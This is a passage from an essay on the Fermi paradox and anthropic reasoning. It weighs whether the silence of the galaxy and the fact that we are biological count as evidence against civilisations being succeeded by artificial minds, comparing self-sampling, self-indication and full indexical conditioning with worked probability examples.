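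The history of radio on Earth supports part of this. Between about 1930 and 1990, a small number of powerful transmitters broadcast in narrow frequency bands, the kind of signal most searches look for. Since then, people have switched to large numbers of weak digital devices that spread their signals over wider bands. Garrett concludes that searches are already partly mismatched with our own technology.

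Garrett's explanation depends on technology growing exponentially until every detectable sign of it has gone. At the highest growth rate, 1 a year, K would increase about 22,000-fold every decade and by a factor with 44 digits over a century. Energy use cannot grow that fast for long, and a civilisation that reached its limits inside our detection window would stay visible. Garrett acknowledges physical limits. He also notes that waste heat and large structures can remain detectable after the window has closed, so he recommends searching for them. The formula also does not explain why no machines have colonised the solar system, since we would notice a dismantled planet whatever technology had been used.

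The formula applies to any fast-growing civilisation, whoever controls it. A biological species that kept AI as a tool and doubled its technology every five years would disappear from view as quickly as a machine civilisation that grew at the same rate. Even if we have detected no civilisations because each is visible only briefly, that is no reason to think that machines have taken over anywhere.

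### Ivliev's missing probes

Sergey Ivliev, an independent researcher in Vienna, argues that advanced civilisations would be quiet but would still send hardware to other stars. If a civilisation's machines could design, build and repair industrial systems in space with little help from living beings, it could protect itself against disaster by placing archives and small automatic factories there.

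His estimates suggest that this would require few resources. A 10-kilogram probe travelling at 1 per cent of the speed of light carries 12.5 gigawatt-hours of kinetic energy, about as much as the sunlight falling on a square kilometre of space near the Earth in nine hours. Launching one probe a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach each of the roughly 10,000 stars within 100 light years. If each successful probe built two or three more, there would be between a million and a billion probes within a few million years. By Ivliev's estimate, probes could cross the galaxy in about 10 million years, less than 0.1 per cent of its age, even without a faster design.

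He summarises the decision in a simple condition. A civilisation has reason to send probes if

risk of disaster at home × value of surviving it > cost of the probes

Making a backup would take a tiny part of an advanced civilisation's energy budget, so Ivliev expects at least some civilisations to meet the condition. He is partly answering the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that rational machines would give up galactic expansion because people want it mainly for prestige or romance. Ivliev agrees that machines might reject an empire, but not that all of them would refuse to make a backup.

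Ivliev then considers four explanations for why nobody has found such probes. Perhaps no suitable civilisation arose close enough, the probes are very sparse, our instruments cannot detect them, or every civilisation has decided against them. He prefers the first because it doesn't require civilisations to coordinate or all make the same choice. He concludes that old, stable civilisations with self-maintaining industry in space probably never arose within reach of us.

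This conclusion assumes that we would have noticed the probes. Yet Ivliev describes them as small, mostly dormant and hard to detect, and says that searches for such objects are underdeveloped. We would almost certainly have missed a 10-kilogram object on an asteroid. The stronger his case that expansion would be quiet, the less the lack of evidence shows that it never happened. A thorough search of the Moon, the asteroids and stable orbits that found nothing would make his inference much stronger.

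The absence of alien probes would be evidence more about whether civilisations develop space industry than about whether they produce artificial successors. A biological species that remained in charge could send probes for the same reasons as machine successors, and machine successors might stay on one planet.

### Dougan's obedient tools

In *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, Dougan (2026) infers from the absence of detected civilisations that machines never become successors, the opposite of what Schneider and Dick conclude.

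Dougan begins with falling birth rates. The average number of children per woman worldwide fell from 5.3 in 1963 to 2.2 in 2023, close to the 2.1 needed to keep a population steady. He projects that it will eventually settle at about 1.35, which would reduce humanity to 10 million people by about 2550 and 10,000 by about 3000. He thinks other intelligent species would follow the same course once they had medicine, contraception and comfortable lives, with machines doing more and more of the work as their populations shrank.

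Dougan argues that if those machines became conscious, they would colonise the galaxy and we would see them. Since we don't, he concludes that machines remain tools and stop working once nobody needs them. On this view, a civilisation would build capable machines, but they would not take over from it or outlast it.

His argument depends on machines expanding if and only if they are conscious, but either half of that condition could be false. A conscious machine might prefer not to expand, and an unconscious one could follow an instruction to copy itself, just as bacteria spread without, as far as anyone knows, being conscious. An unconscious machine could also keep running after its makers had gone, if it could repair itself and nobody had told it to stop.

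Dougan also has to assume that other civilisations existed. If none did, we would detect none, whatever machines are capable of. His population forecast is equally uncertain, because it extends a trend of about 60 years over many centuries. If families that want more children pass that preference on, they will make up a growing share of later generations, which could stop the decline long before extinction.

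### Perhaps there is nobody to see

All these explanations assume that we should expect other civilisations to exist. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argue that this assumption is a mistake. People usually choose a single value for each factor in the Drake equation, multiply the values, and get a large number of civilisations. This hides how little anyone knows about some of the factors, especially the chance that life begins.

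Suppose, for example, that the chance of life beginning on a suitable planet is equally likely to be one in ten or one in a trillion trillion. If the galaxy has a billion suitable planets, the average of the two predictions is about 50 million planets with life, but there is still a 50 per cent chance that the Earth is the only one. Detecting no other civilisations would therefore be surprising only to someone who had calculated the average without considering both possibilities.

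Sandberg, Drexler and Ord applied this idea to the whole Drake equation, using ranges of values, as De Visscher later did. De Visscher reports that when they used published values, about 30 per cent of the combinations left us alone in the Milky Way. Even before taking astronomical observations into account, they found it not at all unlikely that we are alone in the observable universe. They therefore see no good reason in the Fermi paradox to be pessimistic about humanity's survival.

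The same reasoning weakens the evidence against succession. The more strongly someone expected the galaxy to be otherwise empty, the less silence should change her view of what civilisations do. Suppose she gives a 50 per cent probability to the claim that most civilisations produce visibly expanding successors and, independently, a 30 per cent probability to an otherwise empty galaxy. If she believes that many civilisations would certainly have produced visible machines if the claim were true, silence lowers her probability for the claim to 23 per cent. If she had already been 90 per cent sure that the galaxy was empty, her probability for the claim would fall only to 47 per cent.

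Discoveries in biology could change the strength of this evidence. If we found that life had begun independently on Mars, for example, an empty galaxy would be less probable, and the absence of detected civilisations would be stronger evidence against visibly expanding successors.

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson and three colleagues, 2021) presents a model intended mainly to explain why humanity appeared so early in the history of the universe. The paper defines a civilisation as loud if it expands fast, lasts long and visibly changes the space it occupies, and as quiet if it lacks at least one of these features. A machine successor that stayed on its home planet for a billion years would be quiet. In the model, loud civilisations arise at random places and times, spread outwards, and prevent new ones from arising in the regions they fill.

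In the model, loud civilisations can exist even though we see none, because they may be so far away that their light has not reached us. If one began expanding a billion light years away at half the speed of light, we could see it for a billion years before it arrived. At 90 per cent of the speed of light, we would have only about 110 million years' notice. The lack of detections is therefore weaker evidence against fast expansion in distant galaxies than against expansion that began long ago in our own.

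If loud civilisations develop from quiet ones, a limit on the number of loud ones also limits the number of quiet ones. The model implies that we should expect our galaxy to have ever had at least one other quiet civilisation only if fewer than about one in 10,000 quiet civilisations turn loud. So anyone who believes that the galaxy has had many civilisations, and that most produced successors, must also believe that almost none of those successors became loud.

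Ivliev questions the assumption that an expanding civilisation would be easy to see. If machines spread using small, inactive probes, they could already have reached many stars without producing any sign astronomers have looked for. The model would then constrain estimates of how many civilisations remake whole galaxies, but not of how many produce artificial successors.

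## If artificial successors are common, why are we biological?

We can also test the succession claim against the fact that we are biological. If most technological civilisations leave conscious machine successors that vastly outnumber their makers, then nearly all observers who ever exist are artificial. *The Universe Learning Itself* (2025) suggests that a randomly chosen observer in such a universe might be more likely to be artificial than biological. Since we are biological, perhaps successors are rare. Pereira (2017) uses this reasoning in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* to argue that conscious superintelligent machines are probably uncommon across the universe.

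### Ten thousand to one

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that every civilisation produces 10¹¹ biological observers, roughly the number of people born on Earth so far. Under the hypothesis "always", 10¹⁵ artificial observers follow them in each civilisation, while under "never", none do.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's self-sampling assumption is that you should reason as if you were a random member of your reference class. If that class contains every observer who ever lives, your chance of being biological is 1 under "never", and under "always" it is

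10¹¹ / (10¹¹ + 10¹⁵) ≈ 1 / 10,000

Our being biological therefore favours "never" over "always" by about 10,000 to 1. Someone who had been 99 per cent sure of "always" would end up about 1 per cent sure of it.

Pereira defends this way of reasoning with the example of a gene that slightly affects how people see colours. If 95 per cent of people have one variant, you should be 95 per cent confident that you have it. Likewise, someone who knows her own variant but not which one is more common should guess that most people share hers.

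The figure of 10,000 to 1 comes from comparing two extremes. If a share p of civilisations leave successors, the chance of being biological is 1/(1 + 10,000p). With a flat prior for p, finding that we are biological lowers the probability that most civilisations leave successors from 50 to about 7.5 per cent. That drop is large, but far smaller than a ratio of 10,000 to 1 would produce, because even a share of a few per cent would make biological observers rare.

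The figure also holds only if successors are certain to be numerous. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that every civilisation's successor is a single enormous mind. Our being biological would then be unsurprising, so the evidence against "always" shrinks to about 10 to 1. That evidence counts mostly against large populations of machines, and a single machine could succeed a civilisation just as completely.

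Counting animals as observers would also undermine the argument. Suppose 10¹⁸ conscious animals live on each civilisation's planet over its history, whether or not machines follow. Because 10¹⁵ machines would add only 0.1 per cent to the total, the chance of being a person is about one in ten million under both hypotheses, and our being people is almost no evidence for either.

Pereira avoids this by weighting observers by how much conscious experience they have, so that a person counts for more than a mouse and a superintelligent machine for more than a person. He hopes that a measure from integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, could supply the weights. But he introduces these weights because people would otherwise be very atypical observers. This builds our typicality into the method, so the method only weakly supports the conclusion.

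### Three ways to cancel the evidence

Under the self-indication assumption, you should reason as if you were a random member of all possible observers, and not only of those who actually exist. *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (2017) notes that this normally favours worlds with many observers. "Always" has about 10,000 times as many observers as "never", so it starts with 10,000 times the weight. Being biological then reduces its weight by the same factor:

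- always: (10¹¹ + 10¹⁵) × 10¹¹ / (10¹¹ + 10¹⁵) = 10¹¹
- never: 10¹¹ × 1 = 10¹¹

Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely on other grounds would still think so. If "always" were true, biological observers would still be a tiny minority, but being one of them would no longer be evidence against that hypothesis.

The statistician Radford Neal gives an example that supports this extra weight in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006). A sailor visits a woman in each of two ports and tosses a coin to decide how many children to have. If it lands tails, he has a child with each woman, and if it lands heads, he has only one, with the woman whose port comes first in a guidebook. A child who has never seen the guidebook should put the chance that she is his only child at 1/3. Her mother was certain to have a child after tails but had only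 a one in two chance after heads, so her own existence is evidence for tails.

The usual objection to the self-indication assumption is the "Presumptuous Philosopher" thought experiment, in which a philosopher becomes almost certain that the universe is enormously populous without looking at it. In *The Noonday Argument*, Lacki (2021) objects that nobody starts out believing that a galactic future is 10²⁰ times as likely as extinction in 2100.

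Counting only biological observers also cancels the evidence, because everyone in the reference class is then biological under either hypothesis. A defender of this restriction can say that a human could never have been a machine. But a person who counted only people with her own gene variant would also learn nothing from having it, even though having it is plainly evidence about other people's genes.

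Artificial successors may not be conscious. *The Anthropic Principle Tells Us That AGI Will Not Be Conscious*, a forum post, treats our being biological as slight evidence that they are not. Searle argues against the idea that computers could be conscious. Pereira replies that nerve cells also fire blindly, and that even if Searle is right about computers, engineers might build a conscious machine that works on the same principles as a brain. Still, the possibility of unconscious successors limits what our being biological can prove, because a universe with few artificial observers could have many of them.

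To show where the two assumptions differ, a commenter on the post imagines two universes, each with 10¹¹ people who build machines that kill them. In one universe the machines are conscious and multiply to 10⁵⁰. People who use the self-sampling assumption are practically certain that they live in the universe without conscious machines, and half of them are wrong. Another commenter answers that hardly any observers are wrong if one also counts the machines. The two commenters disagree about whether a rule should give the right answer to most observers or to most observers in our position.

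### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument, which Carter and Leslie developed, applies the self-sampling assumption to birth rank, a person's place in the order in which people are born. If N people ever live, the chance of having any particular birth rank is 1/N, so a low rank is evidence that N is small. In Neal's example, someone thinks it equally likely that 10¹¹ or 10¹⁴ people will ever live, and the larger number would require humanity to colonise the galaxy. When she takes into account her birth rank of about 60 billion, the probability she assigns to colonisation falls from 1 in 2 to about 1 in 1,000.

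If machines count as later births in the same sequence, the chance of having our birth rank is one in 10¹¹ under "never" and about one in 10¹⁵ under "always", the same factor of 10,000. But our rank would be just as improbable if a civilisation kept its machines as tools and had 10¹⁵ biological members. Once we take birth ranks into account, the evidence counts against all populous futures and does not favour organisms over machines. The succession claim is about long-lived civilisations, and many of those would be populous whether organisms or machines were in charge.

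Neal thinks the Doomsday argument must be wrong because its result depends on arbitrary choices. Under the argument, if archaeologists found that an extra 10¹¹ people had lived in ancient China, the odds of colonising the galaxy would double. If our descendants put computers in their brains before they left for other stars, the result would depend on whether we still called those descendants human.

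Lacki objects to the strength of the conclusions. For some theories about the future, the argument produces odds of more than 10⁴⁰ to 1. With odds like that, even if astronomers discovered a society spanning a galaxy, we would have to conclude that they had faked the data. The milder odds in the successor example cause a similar problem. Suppose astronomers report a message from a machine civilisation, and the chance that fraud or error would produce such a report is one in 1,000. Someone who started with even odds and accepted the argument's 10,000 to 1 against machines would still put the odds at 10 to 1 that the report was false.

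The same reasoning also favours the view that only one observer exists, and Lacki considers that enough to reject the reasoning. He accepts that a Doomsday argument can work for an outsider. An outsider who picked one observer at random from all of history and found an organism would have good evidence that machines were not the great majority, but nobody picked us that way.

### Olum's conflict

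In *Conflict between anthropic reasoning and observation* (2004), the physicist Ken Olum showed that a similar argument arises even if we ignore everyone who has yet to be born. He assumes an infinite universe, in which some civilisations must already have filled their galaxies. If such a civilisation has settled a billion planets with ten billion individuals each, it has 10¹⁹ members, a billion times as many as ours. Even if only one civilisation in ten is that large, just one observer in a hundred million lives in a small one, as we do.

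Olum concludes that either the reasoning or our picture of how civilisations grow is wrong. One possible answer is to think of ourselves as a typical civilisation rather than as typical individuals. In the earlier example, if each biological civilisation and each successor counted once, half of all civilisations would be biological under "always", so the evidence against "always" would be only 2 to 1.

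Olum is not convinced by this answer. He imagines an experiment that divides people into groups of 10 and groups of 1,000, with the same number of groups of each size. You should expect to be in a large group, because about 99 per cent of the participants are, and discussing the question with the rest of your group doesn't change that expectation.

He also considers whether members of large civilisations have stopped asking such questions. He objects that civilisations that have found the Higgs particle no longer wonder about its mass either. If physicists left those civilisations out, they could never learn anything from failing to find the particle. The same objection applies to anyone who dismisses our being biological as evidence by arguing that only biological beings ask about it.

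The explanation Olum finds most reasonable is a combination of many obstacles. If nine obstacles each stopped 90 per cent of civilisations, only one in a billion would grow large. *Defining Civilization utilizing Anthropic Reasoning*, a reply to Olum, also accepts anthropic reasoning and suggests that our ideas about the universe or about colonisation may be wrong. Neither explanation is specific to machines, since Olum's colonists could be organisms. If they are right that large populations are rare, most successors could still be machines that stayed at home in small numbers.

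### Whitmire's young species

In *Implication of our technological species being first and early*, Whitmire (2017) compares species rather than individuals and assumes that humanity is typical of the technological species that exist now. We are the first such species on our planet, and we have had electronic technology for only about 100 years. Most others should therefore also be young and the first on their planets.

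He infers from our youth as a technological species that such species are short-lived. If their ages were spread evenly between zero and a billion years, only one in ten million would be as young as ours. For our age of 100 years to fall within the middle 95 per cent of an even spread, the oldest species could be no more than 4,000 years old. With a bell-shaped spread, he estimates that a typical species lasts about 500 years or less.

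He infers from our being first that technological species usually destroy their biospheres when they die out. The Earth will stay habitable for people for another 1.3 billion years, long enough, he estimates, for technological species to have between 4.6 and 23 opportunities to evolve in total. If we were equally likely to belong to any of these species, the probability of our being first would be only 1/4.6 to 1/23. If the first species usually ruins the planet for the rest, we are certain to be first. If these two hypotheses start out equally likely, our being first raises the probability of the second to between 82 and 96 per cent.

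We can learn little about machines from Whitmire's argument because he defines a technological species as a biological one. He justifies the definition by saying that we would be untypical if most such species were not biological, which assumes the point at issue. Dick and Schneider would also expect the short lifetimes he describes, since they think machines soon take over from biological species. If the machines then prevented other species from evolving, we would also expect to be first.

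Critics object that a species asks these questions soon after it acquires modern technology, so one that will last a billion years would reach the same gloomy conclusion as one that will last a century. In a follow-up letter, Whitmire (2018) accepts this but says it only narrows the reference class to young species, in which we are typical by definition. He compares humanity to a student who learns about typicality at college and correctly concludes that her age is typical of people in general. The comparison works because we know how long people live. He admits that the same reasoning would fail for infants, and nobody knows whether our species is more like the student or the infant.

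Ćirković and Balbi (2019) make a more basic objection in *Copernicanism and the Typicality in Time*, arguing that being typical in time, unlike being typical in space, can never have a precise general meaning. One of Whitmire's own examples also conflicts with his assumption. He says the average lifetime could still be long if 99 per cent of species lasted 100 years and 1 per cent lasted a billion years. But the long-lived species would then make up nearly all of those existing at any moment, and a species as young as ours would be extremely untypical.

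Whitmire himself rejects the Doomsday argument. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians could use the serial numbers of captured tanks to estimate how many tanks Germany had, but not how many it would ever build, because they could not sample tanks that did not exist yet. He argues that we likewise cannot be a random sample from a group that includes future people. If he is right, the calculation should exclude machines that may one day exist on Earth but still include any that already exist elsewhere.

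Leslie's reply, which Pereira quotes, imagines an experimenter who gives emeralds to three people in one century and to 5,000 people in a later one. If you receive an emerald and don't know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one, even though the 5,000 people would not exist yet if you were wrong. But Leslie's example stipulates that the 5,000 people will exist, whereas the question here is whether successors will.

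### Full Indexical Conditioning

Brewer and colleagues tried to make this kind of reasoning clearer. They illustrate their method, Full Indexical Conditioning, with Alice, their imaginary prisoner from Wales. Alice uses everything she knows about herself, including all her memories, instead of starting from the assumption that she is typical. She multiplies the probability that someone exactly like her exists by the probability that, out of everyone who exists, she is the one whose data are under analysis.

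They do not discuss artificial successors, but the method extends to them directly. Let N_b be the number of biological observers, N_a the number of artificial ones, and ε the tiny chance that any given biological observer has exactly Alice's memories. The likelihood is then

(N_b × ε) × 1 / (N_b + N_a)

N_b and ε are the same under both hypotheses, so only the denominator affects the comparison. It is about 10,000 times as large under "always", which gives the same 10,000 to 1 ratio as the self-sampling assumption.

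Neal's earlier method, Full Non-indexical Conditioning, uses only the probability that someone with Alice's memories exists (the part in the first pair of brackets). That probability is the same under both hypotheses, so being biological is no evidence either way. Brewer and colleagues reject this method because it leads to the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusions. Even in her cell, Alice would conclude from her existence alone, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that life begins on more than one suitable planet in a thousand.

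Full Indexical Conditioning also makes it harder to cancel the evidence. The reference class must be at least as broad as the question, so anyone asking about machines must include them. Membership does not depend on consciousness either. Brewer and colleagues imagine a professor who writes a program to analyse its user's memories and cannot predict who will use it. A machine with memories could presumably use the program even if it were not conscious.

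They add that the choice of reference class does not affect substantive conclusions as long as the class is broad enough. But that depends on what else one believes. If someone is sure that 10¹⁸ animals exist either way, adding them to the class almost eliminates the 10,000-to-1 difference.

Brewer and colleagues describe being a conscious human as only "weak evidence" that humans make up much of the conscious population. The likelihood is the share of observers who are like Alice, so its effect depends on which shares she thought possible beforehand. They note that the share that best fits her data is 100 per cent, with Alice alone in the universe. They also accept that the method misleads people from small countries, as it misled Alice about Wales. If technological civilisations always produce artificial successors, the method similarly misleads everyone who lives before the machines.

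### Choosing a rule

The table shows how strongly being biological counts against "always", compared with "never", under each way of reasoning.

| Way of reasoning | Odds against "always" | Disputed assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Self-sampling among people and machines | 10,000 to 1 | We can treat ourselves as a random draw |
| Self-sampling with animals included | 1.001 to 1 | A mouse counts as much as a person |
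| Each civilisation counts once | 2 to 1 | Groups matter and their size does not |
| Self-indication | Even | Populous worlds deserve more weight in advance |
| Only biological observers count | Even | We could not have been machines |
| Machines are not conscious | Even | Only conscious beings count, and machines are not among them |
| Full Non-indexical Conditioning | Even | It is enough that someone with our memories exists |
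| Full Indexical Conditioning | 10,000 to 1 | We must also allow for whose data are under analysis |

We can't decide between these rows by observing that we are biological, because people who live before any takeover are biological whether or not machines follow. Balbi and Lingam think that no reference class suits our situation in general, and that the choice of class needs its own justification for each problem.

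Someone who cannot choose among the rules could divide her confidence among them. Suppose she starts with even odds between "always" and "never" and trusts self-sampling and self-indication equally. The probability of "always" would fall to about 0.01 per cent under self-sampling and stay at 50 per cent under self-indication, so the average is about 25 per cent. If she gave self-sampling only a one in ten chance of being right, the average would be 45 per cent.
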